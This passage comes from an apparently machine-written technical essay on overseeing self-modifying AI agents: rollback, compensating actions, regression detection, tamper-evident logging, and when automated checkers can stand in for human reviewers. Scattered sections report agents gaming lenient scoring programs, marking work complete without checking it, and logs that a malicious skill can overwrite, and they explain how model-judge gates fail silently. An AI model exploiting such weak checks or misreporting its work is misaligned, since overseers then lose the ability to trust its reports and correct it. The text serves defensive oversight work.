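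A second pilot used two other models, ten tasks and no judge, and measured how far the answers differed in meaning from the unedited agent's. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. The memory consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, so it could hardly have carried the decisive style forward. After the restoration, the answers were also about as far from the originals as those given under the new description with no memory. Perhaps any large addition to the model's input moves its answers this much. Tallam accepts that the pilot does not show that memory was the cause, since no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The pilot also compared each control answer with itself, so it has no noise floor like Wang and Qi's.

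The evidence for this specific mechanism is weak, but the risk is easy to understand and a company can test for it. After restoring the old file, the company can run its probe tasks with and without the memories formed since the change.

Deleting only the faulty memory may leave copies of its content, because the agent may have used it in a summary or a new entry. Deleting every recent memory would also discard useful ones. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective repair. The system logs which memories each claim, plan, action and new memory relied on. Once someone has identified a faulty entry, the repair program follows these links forward to find what relied on it. The program keeps anything that also has independent support, disables derived memories that still contain the faulty facts, and reruns the steps that the answer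 depends on.

On 150 constructed cases, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a model judged what to repair. It kept every harmless memory. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the same failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, so one correct answer is a poor test of whether the fault is gone. The method also needs the links to be recorded before anything goes wrong, because it can't reconstruct them from ordinary text logs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that a team can measure how complete a rollback is only against the affected items it has found.

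### Compensating for what the agent did

Restoring a saved file will not recover a refund that has been paid. For effects like this, the company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. The idea comes from databases. To keep long transactions from blocking others from using the same data, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting them into smaller ones. The system guarantees that either all of the smaller transactions finish or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. In a travel booking, for example, the system would cancel the hotel if the flight booking failed.

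Self-modification raises a slightly different problem, because the agent's actions usually succeed and someone discovers only later that they were wrong. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) covers transactions that appeared valid when the system committed them but turned out to be mistaken for reasons outside the system. A cancellation that the agent carried out correctly under a bad instruction fits this description.

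Compensation rarely leaves the world as it was. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable ones before the agent takes them, and requires explicit permission for the last group. For the support agent, the sorting might look like this:

| What the agent did | Class | Compensation | What remains |
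|---|---|---|---|
| Closed an account but kept its data | Compensable | Reopen the account | A short interruption |
| Paid a refund twice | Partially compensable | Reclaim the second payment | Some customers have spent the money or refuse to return it |
| Gave a customer the wrong cancellation deadline | Partially compensable | Send a correction and credit any charge | The customer may have made other plans |
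| Sent one customer's details to another | Non-compensable | Notify both of them | The second customer has seen the details |

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action needs its own permissions, depends on other systems and may fail. Even finding out what needs compensation can be difficult. If a payment provider returns an error for a refund, the refund may still have gone through, and an agent that tries again could pay the customer twice.

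Designers disagree about when to authorise the remedy. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system on which self-modifying agents run, records how far each outside effect can be rolled back but treats any remedy as a separate operation with its own authorisation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes attaching the remedy to the original permission, because otherwise an agent that receives a task from another agent may be able to act but not to remedy the effects. The Five-Plane architecture also authorises the remedy in advance, in the policy that permits the action.

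For a self-modifying agent, it seems better to authorise routine remedies, such as reopening accounts, in advance, because customers shouldn't have to wait while someone works out who may help them. But the agent that made the mistake should not compensate for it while the bad change is still in place. A prewritten procedure is also safer than letting a model improvise. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on prompts in its recovery steps, which exposes them to hallucination.

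Some losses cannot be reversed. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* opens with a deposit that no compensating action can return to the user. It also argues that making the reversible parts of a task very easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the irreversible parts. A reviewer who sees a "restore" button beside every change may assume that the button restores everything.

### What to save, and for how long

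What the company has to save depends on which part of the agent a lever changes.

| Part changed | What to save before the change | What may remain after restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or character file | The old text | Memories formed under the new text |
| Skill or tool | The old version, or a note that there was none | Later skills that rely on the new version |
| Harness code and settings | The old values and their order | Files and connections that the change created |
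| Memory | The old entries, with links to everything that draws on them | Derived entries that nobody linked |
| Weights | The previous weights | Memories and training material that the changed model produced |

For every row, the company also needs a record of what the agent did while the change was live. Ding and colleagues want each action linked to the stored records that justified it. If the support agent's log also includes the prompt version in use, the company can list the customers who dealt with the bad version. Otherwise it has to investigate every conversation from that week.

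How long to keep all this depends on how long a bad change can go unnoticed. Let $T_{\text{notice}}$ be the longest time the company expects to need to discover a bad change, and $T_{\text{act}}$ the time it then needs to respond. The saved versions last for $T_{\text{copy}}$ and the compensating actions remain available for $T_{\text{remedy}}$. The company can count on reversing the change only if

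$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{act}} \leq \min(T_{\text{copy}},\, T_{\text{remedy}})$$

If the company checks its complaint figures every four weeks and takes up to a week to respond, it has to keep every old version for at least five weeks, since the agent may have made dozens of changes after the bad one. For the self-editing model, at two or three new versions a day, five weeks of copies would take up four to six terabytes, which is affordable for most companies. The company is more likely to run out of time to repair the harm. For example, if it deletes the data of closed accounts after 14 days, it can't fully reopen an account in week five, even though it still has the old prompt.

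Keeping copies forever would cause other problems, because old memories may contain customer data. Sah and colleagues call for encryption, access controls, redaction and limited retention. Restoring an old copy could also bring back information a customer had since asked the company to delete. The company therefore has to apply deletion requests to its saved copies too, or reapply them after every restoration.

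It should also test the undo before relying on it. It can apply a typical change to a test copy of the agent, let the agent work and form memories, restore the old version, and check whether the restored agent's behaviour differs from the original's by more than the noise floor.

How broad a type of change is matters as much as the quality of the saved copy. Restoring the saved prompt reverses a narrow change, such as adding an instruction that makes the agent ask the customer first, and it also reverses any other edit to the prompt. But a bad question mostly wastes a little of customers' time, so the company could treat the narrow change as reversible. It could treat prompt edits in general as reversible only if it had a remedy for everything the agent is able to do.

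## How would anyone notice a bad change?

A company can undo a bad change only after someone has noticed it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had shipped. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three, but they had been live for 34, 15 and 4 days.

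The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The third added a prompt line that limited the length of answers. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The prompt line went through weeks of internal testing with no visible regression. Only a broader set of evaluations, which Anthropic ran after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic says that users' reports of problems made the fixes possible.

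To catch a bad change in time, someone has to know that a change happened and see how it affects the agent's behaviour. Anthropic knew about its changes from the start but couldn't see their effects for weeks. With a self-modifying agent, people may not know that anything changed. If the support agent adds a memory entry overnight and no one is alerted, the first sign of trouble may be a complaint.

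### A score for each part

Tallam's governance load, mentioned earlier, combines visibility with other properties of a layer. For layer $\ell$, the score is

$$g_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell\, c_\ell\, (1 - r_\ell)}{o_\ell + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects later behaviour (its downstream coupling), $r$ its reversibility and $o$ its observability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\varepsilon = 0.05$ keeps the score finite when a layer is almost invisible.

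| Layer | Change rate $\mu$ | Coupling $c$ | Reversibility $r$ | Observability $o$ | Load $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The load for weights is $0.20 \times 1.00 \times 0.90 / 0.20 = 0.90$. This result depends heavily on Tallam's inputs, which are illustrative rather than measured. For example, if a company keeps its old weights and $r$ rises from 0.10 to 0.95, the load falls from 0.90 to 0.05.

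That fall also shows a problem with the formula. A perfectly reversible layer scores zero even if nobody can see what happens in it, even though nobody will reverse a fault they haven't seen. Counting reversibility only to the extent that people can see the change could fix this, with a score of $\mu c (1 - r\,o)$. Keeping the old weights would then lower their score only from 0.20 to 0.17.

The score for self-description is probably too low for a different reason. Its observability is 1.00 because anyone can read the file, but people can read a change without knowing what it will do. Anthropic's prompt line was two short sentences in plain English, and weeks of testing still didn't reveal its effect.

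### Asking the agent what it will break

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can predict the effects of its own changes. The agent revised a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. With each edit, it had to name the tasks it expected to fix and the tasks it might break. The next round of tests, on the same 89 tasks, showed whether its predictions were right.

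| Prediction | Share of actual cases it named | Same, guessing at random | Share of its predictions that came true | Same, guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 51.4% | 10.6% | 33.7% | 6.5% |
| Tasks the edit would break | 11.1% | 5.4% | 11.8% | 5.6% |

The edits raised the overall success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, but the agent failed to predict almost nine in ten of the tasks that got worse. Some of those tasks may have failed by chance, which it couldn't have predicted. The figures also come from one run with one model, GPT-5.4. Still, a reviewer shouldn't be reassured when an agent lists no expected harms. The list of expected fixes is more useful, because the company can automatically reverse an edit that doesn't produce them.

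### Testing for damage

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests each change on old cases instead of relying on the agent's forecast. The agent writes rules for itself, and a program outside its control decides which to keep.

1. **Detect.** An evaluator scores the agent's steps for task completion and coherence. It raises an alarm if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best so far, or if ten steps pass without progress while the best score is still below 0.5. The evaluator then checks the latest step more closely, for example for wrong tool calls. If this confirms the fault, the harness saves the session as a test case.
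2. **Notice.** The harness posts a notice in a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can open it.
3. **Heal.** The agent inspects the faulty step and writes a rule, such as checking the file path before deleting anything.
4. **Validate.** The harness replays up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with some scores that were good and should stay good. The rule must improve the score it targets by at least 0.05 in one failure, and it must not lower any measured score by 0.05 or more in any case.

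The first stage checks the agent's work for faults, and the last checks the change itself. The rule is already active during validation so that it can be tested. If the harness can't replay old sessions, it monitors the next three live ones and keeps the rule if the original failure stops or becomes less frequent. This trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage the rule causes elsewhere.

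Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models and three families of benchmarks. The harness rejected 1,062 of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed, 383 of them based on replay. In 211 of those 383 cases (55%), the rule fixed the failure that prompted it but made a protected score worse. A company that tested only whether a rule fixed the failure it targeted would have kept all 211. In the four runs where replay was impossible, the forward trial rejected no rules.

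The 211 are a poor estimate of how often such rules do damage. With only two protected cases per test, the harness must have missed some harmful rules. It may also have rejected harmless ones, since the agents vary from run to run and nobody repeated the replays. Each rule has 20 chances to fail, because there are five cases with four scores each. If each score had an independent 2% chance of falling by 0.05 through random variation alone, a harmless rule would fail about a third of the time.

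The agents with the harness had a higher average task score in all 16 pairs, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. None of the comparisons included an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the gain may come from the rules and not from the gate. The extra work raised costs to 1.72 times the original and made runs about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

The harness's main limitation, which Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't detect damage to behaviour that its saved cases never test. Suppose the support agent's saved cases all come from customers who cancel their own subscriptions. A new rule that the account holder must confirm every cancellation would pass those cases, even though it would stop a widow from closing her late husband's account. The company can write test cases for the rare situations it thinks of. For the rest, it has to watch what happens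 to real customers.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the support agent resolves 90% of requests, and a change lowers this to 85%. The share varies by chance from day to day, so the company needs enough cases to tell a real fall from bad luck. If $p_1$ is the old success rate and $p_2$ the new one, the number of cases it needs from each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

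With $z_\alpha = 1.645$, the test raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless changes (one-sided significance of 5%). With $z_\beta = 0.842$, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the given size (80% power). Testing for the fall from 90% to 85% then requires $6.18 \times 0.2175 / 0.0025$, or about 540 cases per version.

| Fall in success rate | Cases per version | Time at 200 cases a day | Time at 5 cases a day |
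|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 46 | 6 hours | 9 days |
| 90% to 80% | 155 | 19 hours | 31 days |
| 90% to 85% | 540 | 2.7 days | 108 days |
| 90% to 89% | 11,600 | 58 days | More than 6 years |

These times assume that the company already has enough cases from the old version and learns each outcome immediately. If a customer discovers the mistake on next month's bill, detection takes a month longer. The test also misses one in five falls of the stated size. The overall success rate stays the same if a change helps as many customers as it harms. No ordinary test will catch a one-point fall, though many such falls could add up.

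At five cases a day, the quiet system handles only 35 cases per version if it changes itself every week, too few to reliably detect even a fall from 90% to 70%. The company would have to make the system change less often or have a person review changes before they go live. It would also need to keep old versions for more than 15 weeks to undo a change that caused a five-point drop.

Replaying saved conversations is faster than waiting for new ones. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an agent has become worse, puts the cost of a test run at between $0.01 and $1.00, so 540 runs of both versions would cost about $11 to $1,080 in total. But if the company repeats 50 conversations 11 times each, it learns a lot about those 50 and nothing about other kinds of request. Repetition mainly reduces noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point difference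 takes about nine runs of a whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

A company can also stop a test early when the result is already clear. Checking an ordinary test every day and stopping at the first bad result would cause too many false alarms. *AgentAssay* therefore adapts Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows for repeated checks. The test keeps a running total that measures whether the results fit a success rate of 85% better than one of 90%:

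- Each failure adds $\ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.41$.
- Each success subtracts 0.06, since $\ln(0.85/0.90) = -0.06$.
- The company raises an alarm when the total reaches $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$, and accepts the change when it falls to $\ln(0.20/0.95) = -1.56$.

Seven failures in a row would therefore raise an alarm. If the success rate has fallen to 85%, the test takes about 156 cases on average to detect the drop, compared with about 250 for a test of fixed size. Both numbers assume that a long history has established the old rate of 90%. In the quiet system, the test would shorten detection from 50 days to about a month.

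Knowing which cases a change affects can save even more time. Suppose a change affects one conversation in ten and lowers the success rate there from 90% to 70%. The overall rate falls by only two points, which takes about 3,000 conversations to detect. If the company looks only at the affected conversations, it needs 46 of them, which arrive within about 460 conversations in total. Anthropic's three changes each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague decline that was hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

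### The records that detection needs

The company can identify the affected conversations if its log records which version was in use, but the agent's own log may not be reliable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the runtime write to the log and using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. The events it recommends logging include skill installations, memory updates and permission checks, which are all relevant to self-modification.

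A common safeguard for logs is a hash chain. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. But the chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, does not aim to ensure that the log is complete. So the company should record changes at a point that every change has to pass through and that the agent can't write to, such as the service that stores its prompt and memory.

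The log should also link each change to its source, as Gong and colleagues recommend. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, every edit came with a note on the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause and the expected effect, and version control stored each edit separately. The agent had no write access to the test results or the program that recorded its runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Such records could show that an edit to the support agent's prompt came from a single angry customer's message in the agent's memory.

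Such links are difficult to work out afterwards. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions with a coding agent on one developer's computer. They found 24 pairs of sessions in which one used files that the other had modified. A simple rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs, and the median gap between writing a file and reusing it was 8.8 days. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance also favours recording an event when it happens over reconstructing it at the end.

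The record also has to show whether a change took effect. About 1% of the edits that the coding agent requested (40 of 3,548) failed, but a log of requests alone would list them as done. An edit can also stay in storage after a model decides to withdraw it, as happened with the self-editing model.

Finally, evidence that a change works must be newer than the change. Khan and Kumar K S studied 893 stretches of work in which an agent edited code before handing control back to the developer. They estimate that the agent ran no independent check after its last edit in 23.4% of these stretches (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, 186 (58%) were marked without a check in between.

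The data come from one developer, who is also the first author, and one product. The result depends on what counts as a check. The first version of the classifier put the share of unchecked work at 42.1%, and the last version put it at 25.1%, before a correction for its known errors. The analysis misses tests that the developer ran outside the agent, so it may count work as unchecked that the developer had tested. It also counts failed checks, because it records only that a check ran. The changes were ordinary code edits, and nobody has measured the same gap for changes that agents make to themselves.

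The support agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it tests a new prompt line by replaying 200 conversations, passes, and then rewords the line. The log would show a change and a successful test, but the test used the old wording. To prevent this, the test program can store a fingerprint of the exact version it tested, and the gate can block any version whose fingerprint doesn't match.

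## When can a checker replace the reviewer?

A program can compare two fingerprints without judgment, so that step doesn't need a human reviewer. Deciding whether a new prompt line is good for customers is harder to automate. Under one rule, a type of change is safe to automate only if someone can write down the condition that triggers it and a checker can evaluate that condition.

Suppose the company gives its support agent two standing instructions for changing itself. The first is "raise the retry limit if timeouts exceed 5% of the last 1,000 calls", where the retry limit is the number of times the agent repeats a call to another system that has not answered. The second is "be more helpful". A script can apply the first by counting the timeouts in the log and allowing the change if there are more than 50. Nobody knows what to count for the second, and two managers who read the same conversation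 may disagree about how helpful the agent was.

A checker can replace the reviewer only if the condition it checks is explicit, the evidence is available at the time of the decision, and someone has measured the checker's errors.

The retry trigger is explicit, but it doesn't define a timeout or say how far the limit may rise. If the billing system is slow because it is overloaded, extra retries add to the load, the timeouts continue, and the agent raises the limit again. A safer version would raise the limit by one, to no more than five, and restore the old value if timeouts don't fall over the next 1,000 calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists retry strategy among the settings that a harness could learn to adjust by itself. It also describes keeping permission rules separate from the code that runs the agent, so that people can read and audit the rules.

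The second part rules out some clear conditions because the evidence for them doesn't exist yet. Anyone could score "Add the instruction if it will reduce complaints next month" in a month, but there is nothing to score tonight. The company can use replayed conversations as a substitute, or let the change go live on trial and decide later. The evidence also has to be current. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that revises its own strategy files. Just before applying a revision, its gate checks that the live file is still byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent started from. A review during construction had found that approving an old proposal could silently cancel a newer one. Tayebati and colleagues solve a related problem by making the agent wait after each turn until the evaluator has finished with the latest records.

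The third part is the easiest to skip, because a checker that returns a verdict every time appears to be working.

### A gate that ignored half its instructions

Wang and Qi found such a checker on their own platform. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform builds a training set from records of an agent's work, starting from a few seed tasks. A model judge scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform doesn't train on a set that scores too low. The judge is prompted to reward a large number of seed tasks and to penalise imbalance, where one task supplies most of the examples. Its input even includes the imbalance as a number.

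Wang and Qi tested the gate on training sets whose imbalance they had set by hand. The table shows the gate's average scores over ten runs for one agent, first with the original prompt and then with an added numerical bound: "if the largest seed exceeds 50%, score at most 0.10".

| Seed tasks | Prompt | Evenly spread | 50% from one task | 67% from one task | About 80% from one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
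| 3 | Original | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | With the bound | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 6 | Original | 0.938 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| 6 | With the bound | 0.919 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

With three seed tasks, the original gate returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score after Wang and Qi deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt. No error message appeared. With six seed tasks, the same judge and prompt responded to imbalance, so someone who tested only with six would have concluded the gate worked.

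They tried 172 settings, which make 37 configurations when settings that differ only in the imbalance are grouped together. In 9 of these configurations, the judge gave one constant score. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, the one in production. This count alone is weak evidence against the small model, because 33 of the 37 configurations used it. But on identical inputs with three seed tasks, both larger models' scores changed with the imbalance. The failures also followed no obvious pattern. For a second agent, the small judge worked with three seed tasks but gave a constant score with four, five and eight.

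The numerical bound fixed the problem. On matched inputs, the gate scored unbalanced sets at 0.10 or less in all 30 runs with the bound and in none of the 30 with the original wording. This is good evidence for writing conditions down. The company may not need a model for this part of the check, because the input already contained the number and one line of code could compare it with 50%. The experiment doesn't show that 50% is the right limit.

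Wang and Qi derive two acceptance tests from the case:

- **Delete the signal.** Take a real input, remove every trace of the property that the gate is supposed to judge, and run both versions several times. If the scores are the same, the gate ignores the property. This took them 40 calls.
- **Check the guarantees.** List the request settings that the gate relies on, and for each one send an input that would get a different answer if the setting had no effect. Three of theirs failed. For instance, the company's own gateway dropped the required output format from requests without any warning.

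A team has to repeat the first test whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes. It also has to repeat the second, because providers change what their services support. For the support agent, the company could edit its replayed conversations to remove any sign of whether the account stayed open. If the judge still marks the same conversations as resolved, it is probably relying on the agent's polite last sentence.

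### How often the checker is wrong

Passing the first test shows only that the score responds to the property. To learn whether the verdicts are right, someone has to compare them with a trusted reference on the same cases. The reference can be a program's output or labels that people assigned by hand.

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a misleading summary of the comparison because a useless checker can score higher than a useful one. Suppose 90 of 100 labelled conversations went well. A checker that passes everything is right 90 times, though it catches none of the bad conversations. A checker that passes 81 of the good conversations and catches eight of the ten bad ones is right 89 times.

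Wang and Qi therefore define checker strength, $\sigma$, as the Matthews correlation between the checker's verdicts and the reference. Let $TP$ be the number of good cases the checker passes, $FN$ the good cases it fails, $FP$ the bad cases it passes and $TN$ the bad cases it fails. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A strength of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means perfect disagreement. The second checker above scores $(81 \cdot 8 - 2 \cdot 9)/\sqrt{83 \cdot 90 \cdot 10 \cdot 17} = 0.56$. For the checker that passes everything, the formula gives 0/0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the zero counts with a tiny number, and the score tends to 0 as that number shrinks. Tossing a coin has the same expected score.

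Wang and Qi then measured real checkers on 80 attempts by the airline agent, four at each of 20 test tasks. They judged the checkers against a program that compared the final bookings database with the correct one and, where a task required it, checked what the agent had told the customer. The false-admit rate is the share of bad cases that a checker passes, $FP/(FP+TN)$, and the false-reject rate is the share of good cases that it fails, $FN/(TP+FN)$.

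| Checker | Strength | False-admit rate | False-reject rate | Share passed | Attempts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 80 |
| Database comparison alone | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 80 |
| Model judge | 0.70 | 10% | 21% | 43% | 80 |
| Match with a list of expected actions | 0.67 | 21% | 12% | 53% | 72 |
| Required phrases in the agent's messages | Undefined | Undefined | 0% | 100% | 4 |
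| Pass everything | 0.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |

The database comparison gets a perfect score because it is almost the same test as the reference, which adds something on only four attempts. The model judge and the list of actions perform about equally well but seem to make opposite mistakes, although 20 tasks are too few to be sure. The difference matters for a gate because false admits let harm through, while false rejects only lose a useful change or take some time to read. Wang and Qi therefore want a separate limit on false admits where these would do a lot of harm.

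A company can't predict whether a judge will be more likely to pass wrong answers or fail right ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers passed about 3% of the answers people considered wrong and failed 15% of those they considered right. The judge in *The RAT* (2026) erred the other way. It recognised most successes but also passed many failures, and so overestimated the success rate.

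Showing that a false-admit rate is low takes many bad cases. If a checker's true rate were 5%, it would still catch $n$ separate bad cases in a row with probability $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. A company therefore needs 59 bad cases without a miss before it can claim a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the checker misses one, the company needs 93 cases in total. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs 299 without a miss. If one conversation in ten goes badly, people would have to label about 590 conversations to find 59 bad ones.

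The cases also have to be different from one another. All four of the model judge's false admits came from repeated attempts at one task. The upper limit on its false-admit rate is about 20% if each attempt counts as a separate case, but about 37% if each task counts only once.

### From single verdicts to a decision about a change

These rates describe verdicts on single conversations, while the gate has to decide about a change, usually by comparing many conversations before and after it. Random errors partly cancel out in such a comparison, but they also blur it. If $\theta$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of good cases that the checker passes and $\alpha$ its false-admit rate, then its overall pass rate is

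$$q = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

so a difference between two versions of the agent shrinks by the factor $s - \alpha$, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls the discrimination gap. For the airline judge the gap is $0.79 - 0.10 = 0.69$. If the support agent's success rate fell from 90% to 85%, a judge with these error rates would report a fall from 72.1% to 68.7%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting that takes about 2,160 conversations per version, where perfect verdicts would need 540.

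The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. Suppose a change makes the support agent end every conversation with a cheerful confirmation, and the judge treats this as a sign of success. The judge's false-admit rate then rises, and the reported success rate can improve while the service gets worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates on a calibration set that people have also labelled. For a self-modifying agent, that set should include conversations with the proposed version.

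A numerical threshold can also hide an unmeasured judgment. The rule "Admit the change if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10" is less explicit than the retry trigger, because the meaning of a 7 depends on how generous the judge is. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that applying a cut-off of 7 to a judge's raw scores misstated the share of acceptable answers by a median of 24 percentage points.

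### A third outcome besides yes and no

Wang and Qi combine checker strength with one of their recoverability measures, whether the platform has kept the old version. A change may go live without a person's approval only if the old version exists and the checker's measured strength reaches a minimum, $\sigma_{\min}$. They place their platform's changes as follows:

| | Old version kept | Old version gone |
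|---|---|---|
| **Strength measured and high enough** | Runs unattended: prompts, tool definitions, skills | A person approves, however good the checker |
| **Strength low or unmeasured** | A person approves: weight updates. A filter for training data stays switched off | A person approves: fine-tuning without a saved copy |

A checker can replace the reviewer only if its verdicts are informative and its mistakes are easy to reverse. Even a strong checker makes mistakes, and they may be permanent if the old version is gone. Easy reversal doesn't help if the checker's verdicts are no better than chance, because the platform would keep replacing one arbitrary version with another.

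Weight updates need human review even though the platform keeps the previous weights, because their checker is a learned judge of the kind that failed silently in the case study. The restriction comes from the checker rather than from weights themselves, so a better-measured checker could in principle lift it. Likewise, a prompt edit belongs in the first cell only if the agent has a checker of known strength. An airline agent can be tested against a bookings database, but many agents have nothing comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends human review of new skills before they enter the permanent library, and no weight changes at all in production systems.

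The platform can admit a change, reject it as worse than the current version, or leave it undecided. It leaves a change undecided when the checker's strength hasn't been measured or the old version is gone, and it records which is missing. Without this third outcome, a change that nobody can evaluate would either pass by default or look like a bad change. The record lets a person see which changes are waiting and whether to read the change or measure the checker. A strength measured with an earlier model or earlier settings counts as unmeasured, so a routine upgrade of the checker should stop automatic approvals until someone has run the labelled cases again.

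Refusal also shouldn't depend on the judge's own confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a scheme in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. This can save money, but the paper reports that on prose without a reference answer, every model judge it tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance.

The matrix doesn't set a value for $\sigma_{\min}$, and there is little evidence that it needs one. To test whether weaker checkers choose worse changes, Wang and Qi randomly flipped a growing share of the reference verdicts on eight candidate prompts. They measured how far the chosen prompt's success rate fell below that of a perfect checker's choice. The gap was below half a percentage point at checker strengths of 0.60 and above, then rose to 1.6 points at 0.40 and 6.7 points at about zero. The gap widened as expected,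 but the trend was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, on retail service, showed no trend.

The experiment had little chance of finding an effect, because it used 20 test tasks and Wang and Qi estimate that it needed about 220. The candidates were also so similar that the best one beat the average by only 6.9 points, so even a random choice lost little. Random flips also do less harm than a real judge's errors, which cluster on particular tasks. The case for requiring a strong checker therefore rests mainly on the argument that verdicts unrelated to quality can't be used to pick better candidates. It is still unknown how strong the checker must be, and Wang and Qi advise each platform to work this out from the loss it can tolerate.

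### When the condition misses the point

A checker can apply a written condition perfectly even when that condition is a poor substitute for what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap for software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs that counts a repair as correct if the project's tests pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI systems without knowing who had written them. They would not have merged about half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of those were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

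That half is already adjusted for the inconsistency of the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the same projects had merged. Human verdicts are therefore a noisy reference, and even an excellent checker would look mediocre against them. The share may be lower today, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the AI systems couldn't revise their work after feedback.

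The gap tends to matter more when the system that proposes changes can learn which ones pass. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, proposers exploited lenient scoring programs four times. Two of the operator's checks could be exploited for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), the quality of the test limits how far such an agent can improve. A poor trigger can also do harm without any cheating, as with the support agent's three discounts.

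### Reasons that nobody has written down

One more condition would stop the discounts, but a harder objection to the rule is that people often discover their reasons only when they see a proposal. Zhang's trading agent is a small example. For two and a half weeks, every revision that the agent proposed in its nightly review needed its operator's approval. He approved four and vetoed two. Under both vetoed proposals, the agent would have bought shares close to the market price after a rise. The proposals passed every automatic check and the agent's reasoning was coherent, but the operator believed that the semiconductor industry moves in cycles and that the price would come back down.

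The operator then let revisions from the nightly review go live automatically for five weeks. The agent made 56, and the gates rejected none. The gates checked only a revision's form, such as whether it left the agent's permissions unchanged, and not whether a trading rule was a good idea. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent added in this period, after a median of eight days. By the principle at the start of this section, he should not have automated approval of these revisions, and the removals are some evidence for that principle. But he may have removed the rules because he was reorganising his strategies, not because they were bad. The evidence is also limited because he is the study's first author, traded with simulated money, and wrote down his reason for the vetoes about two weeks after the second one.

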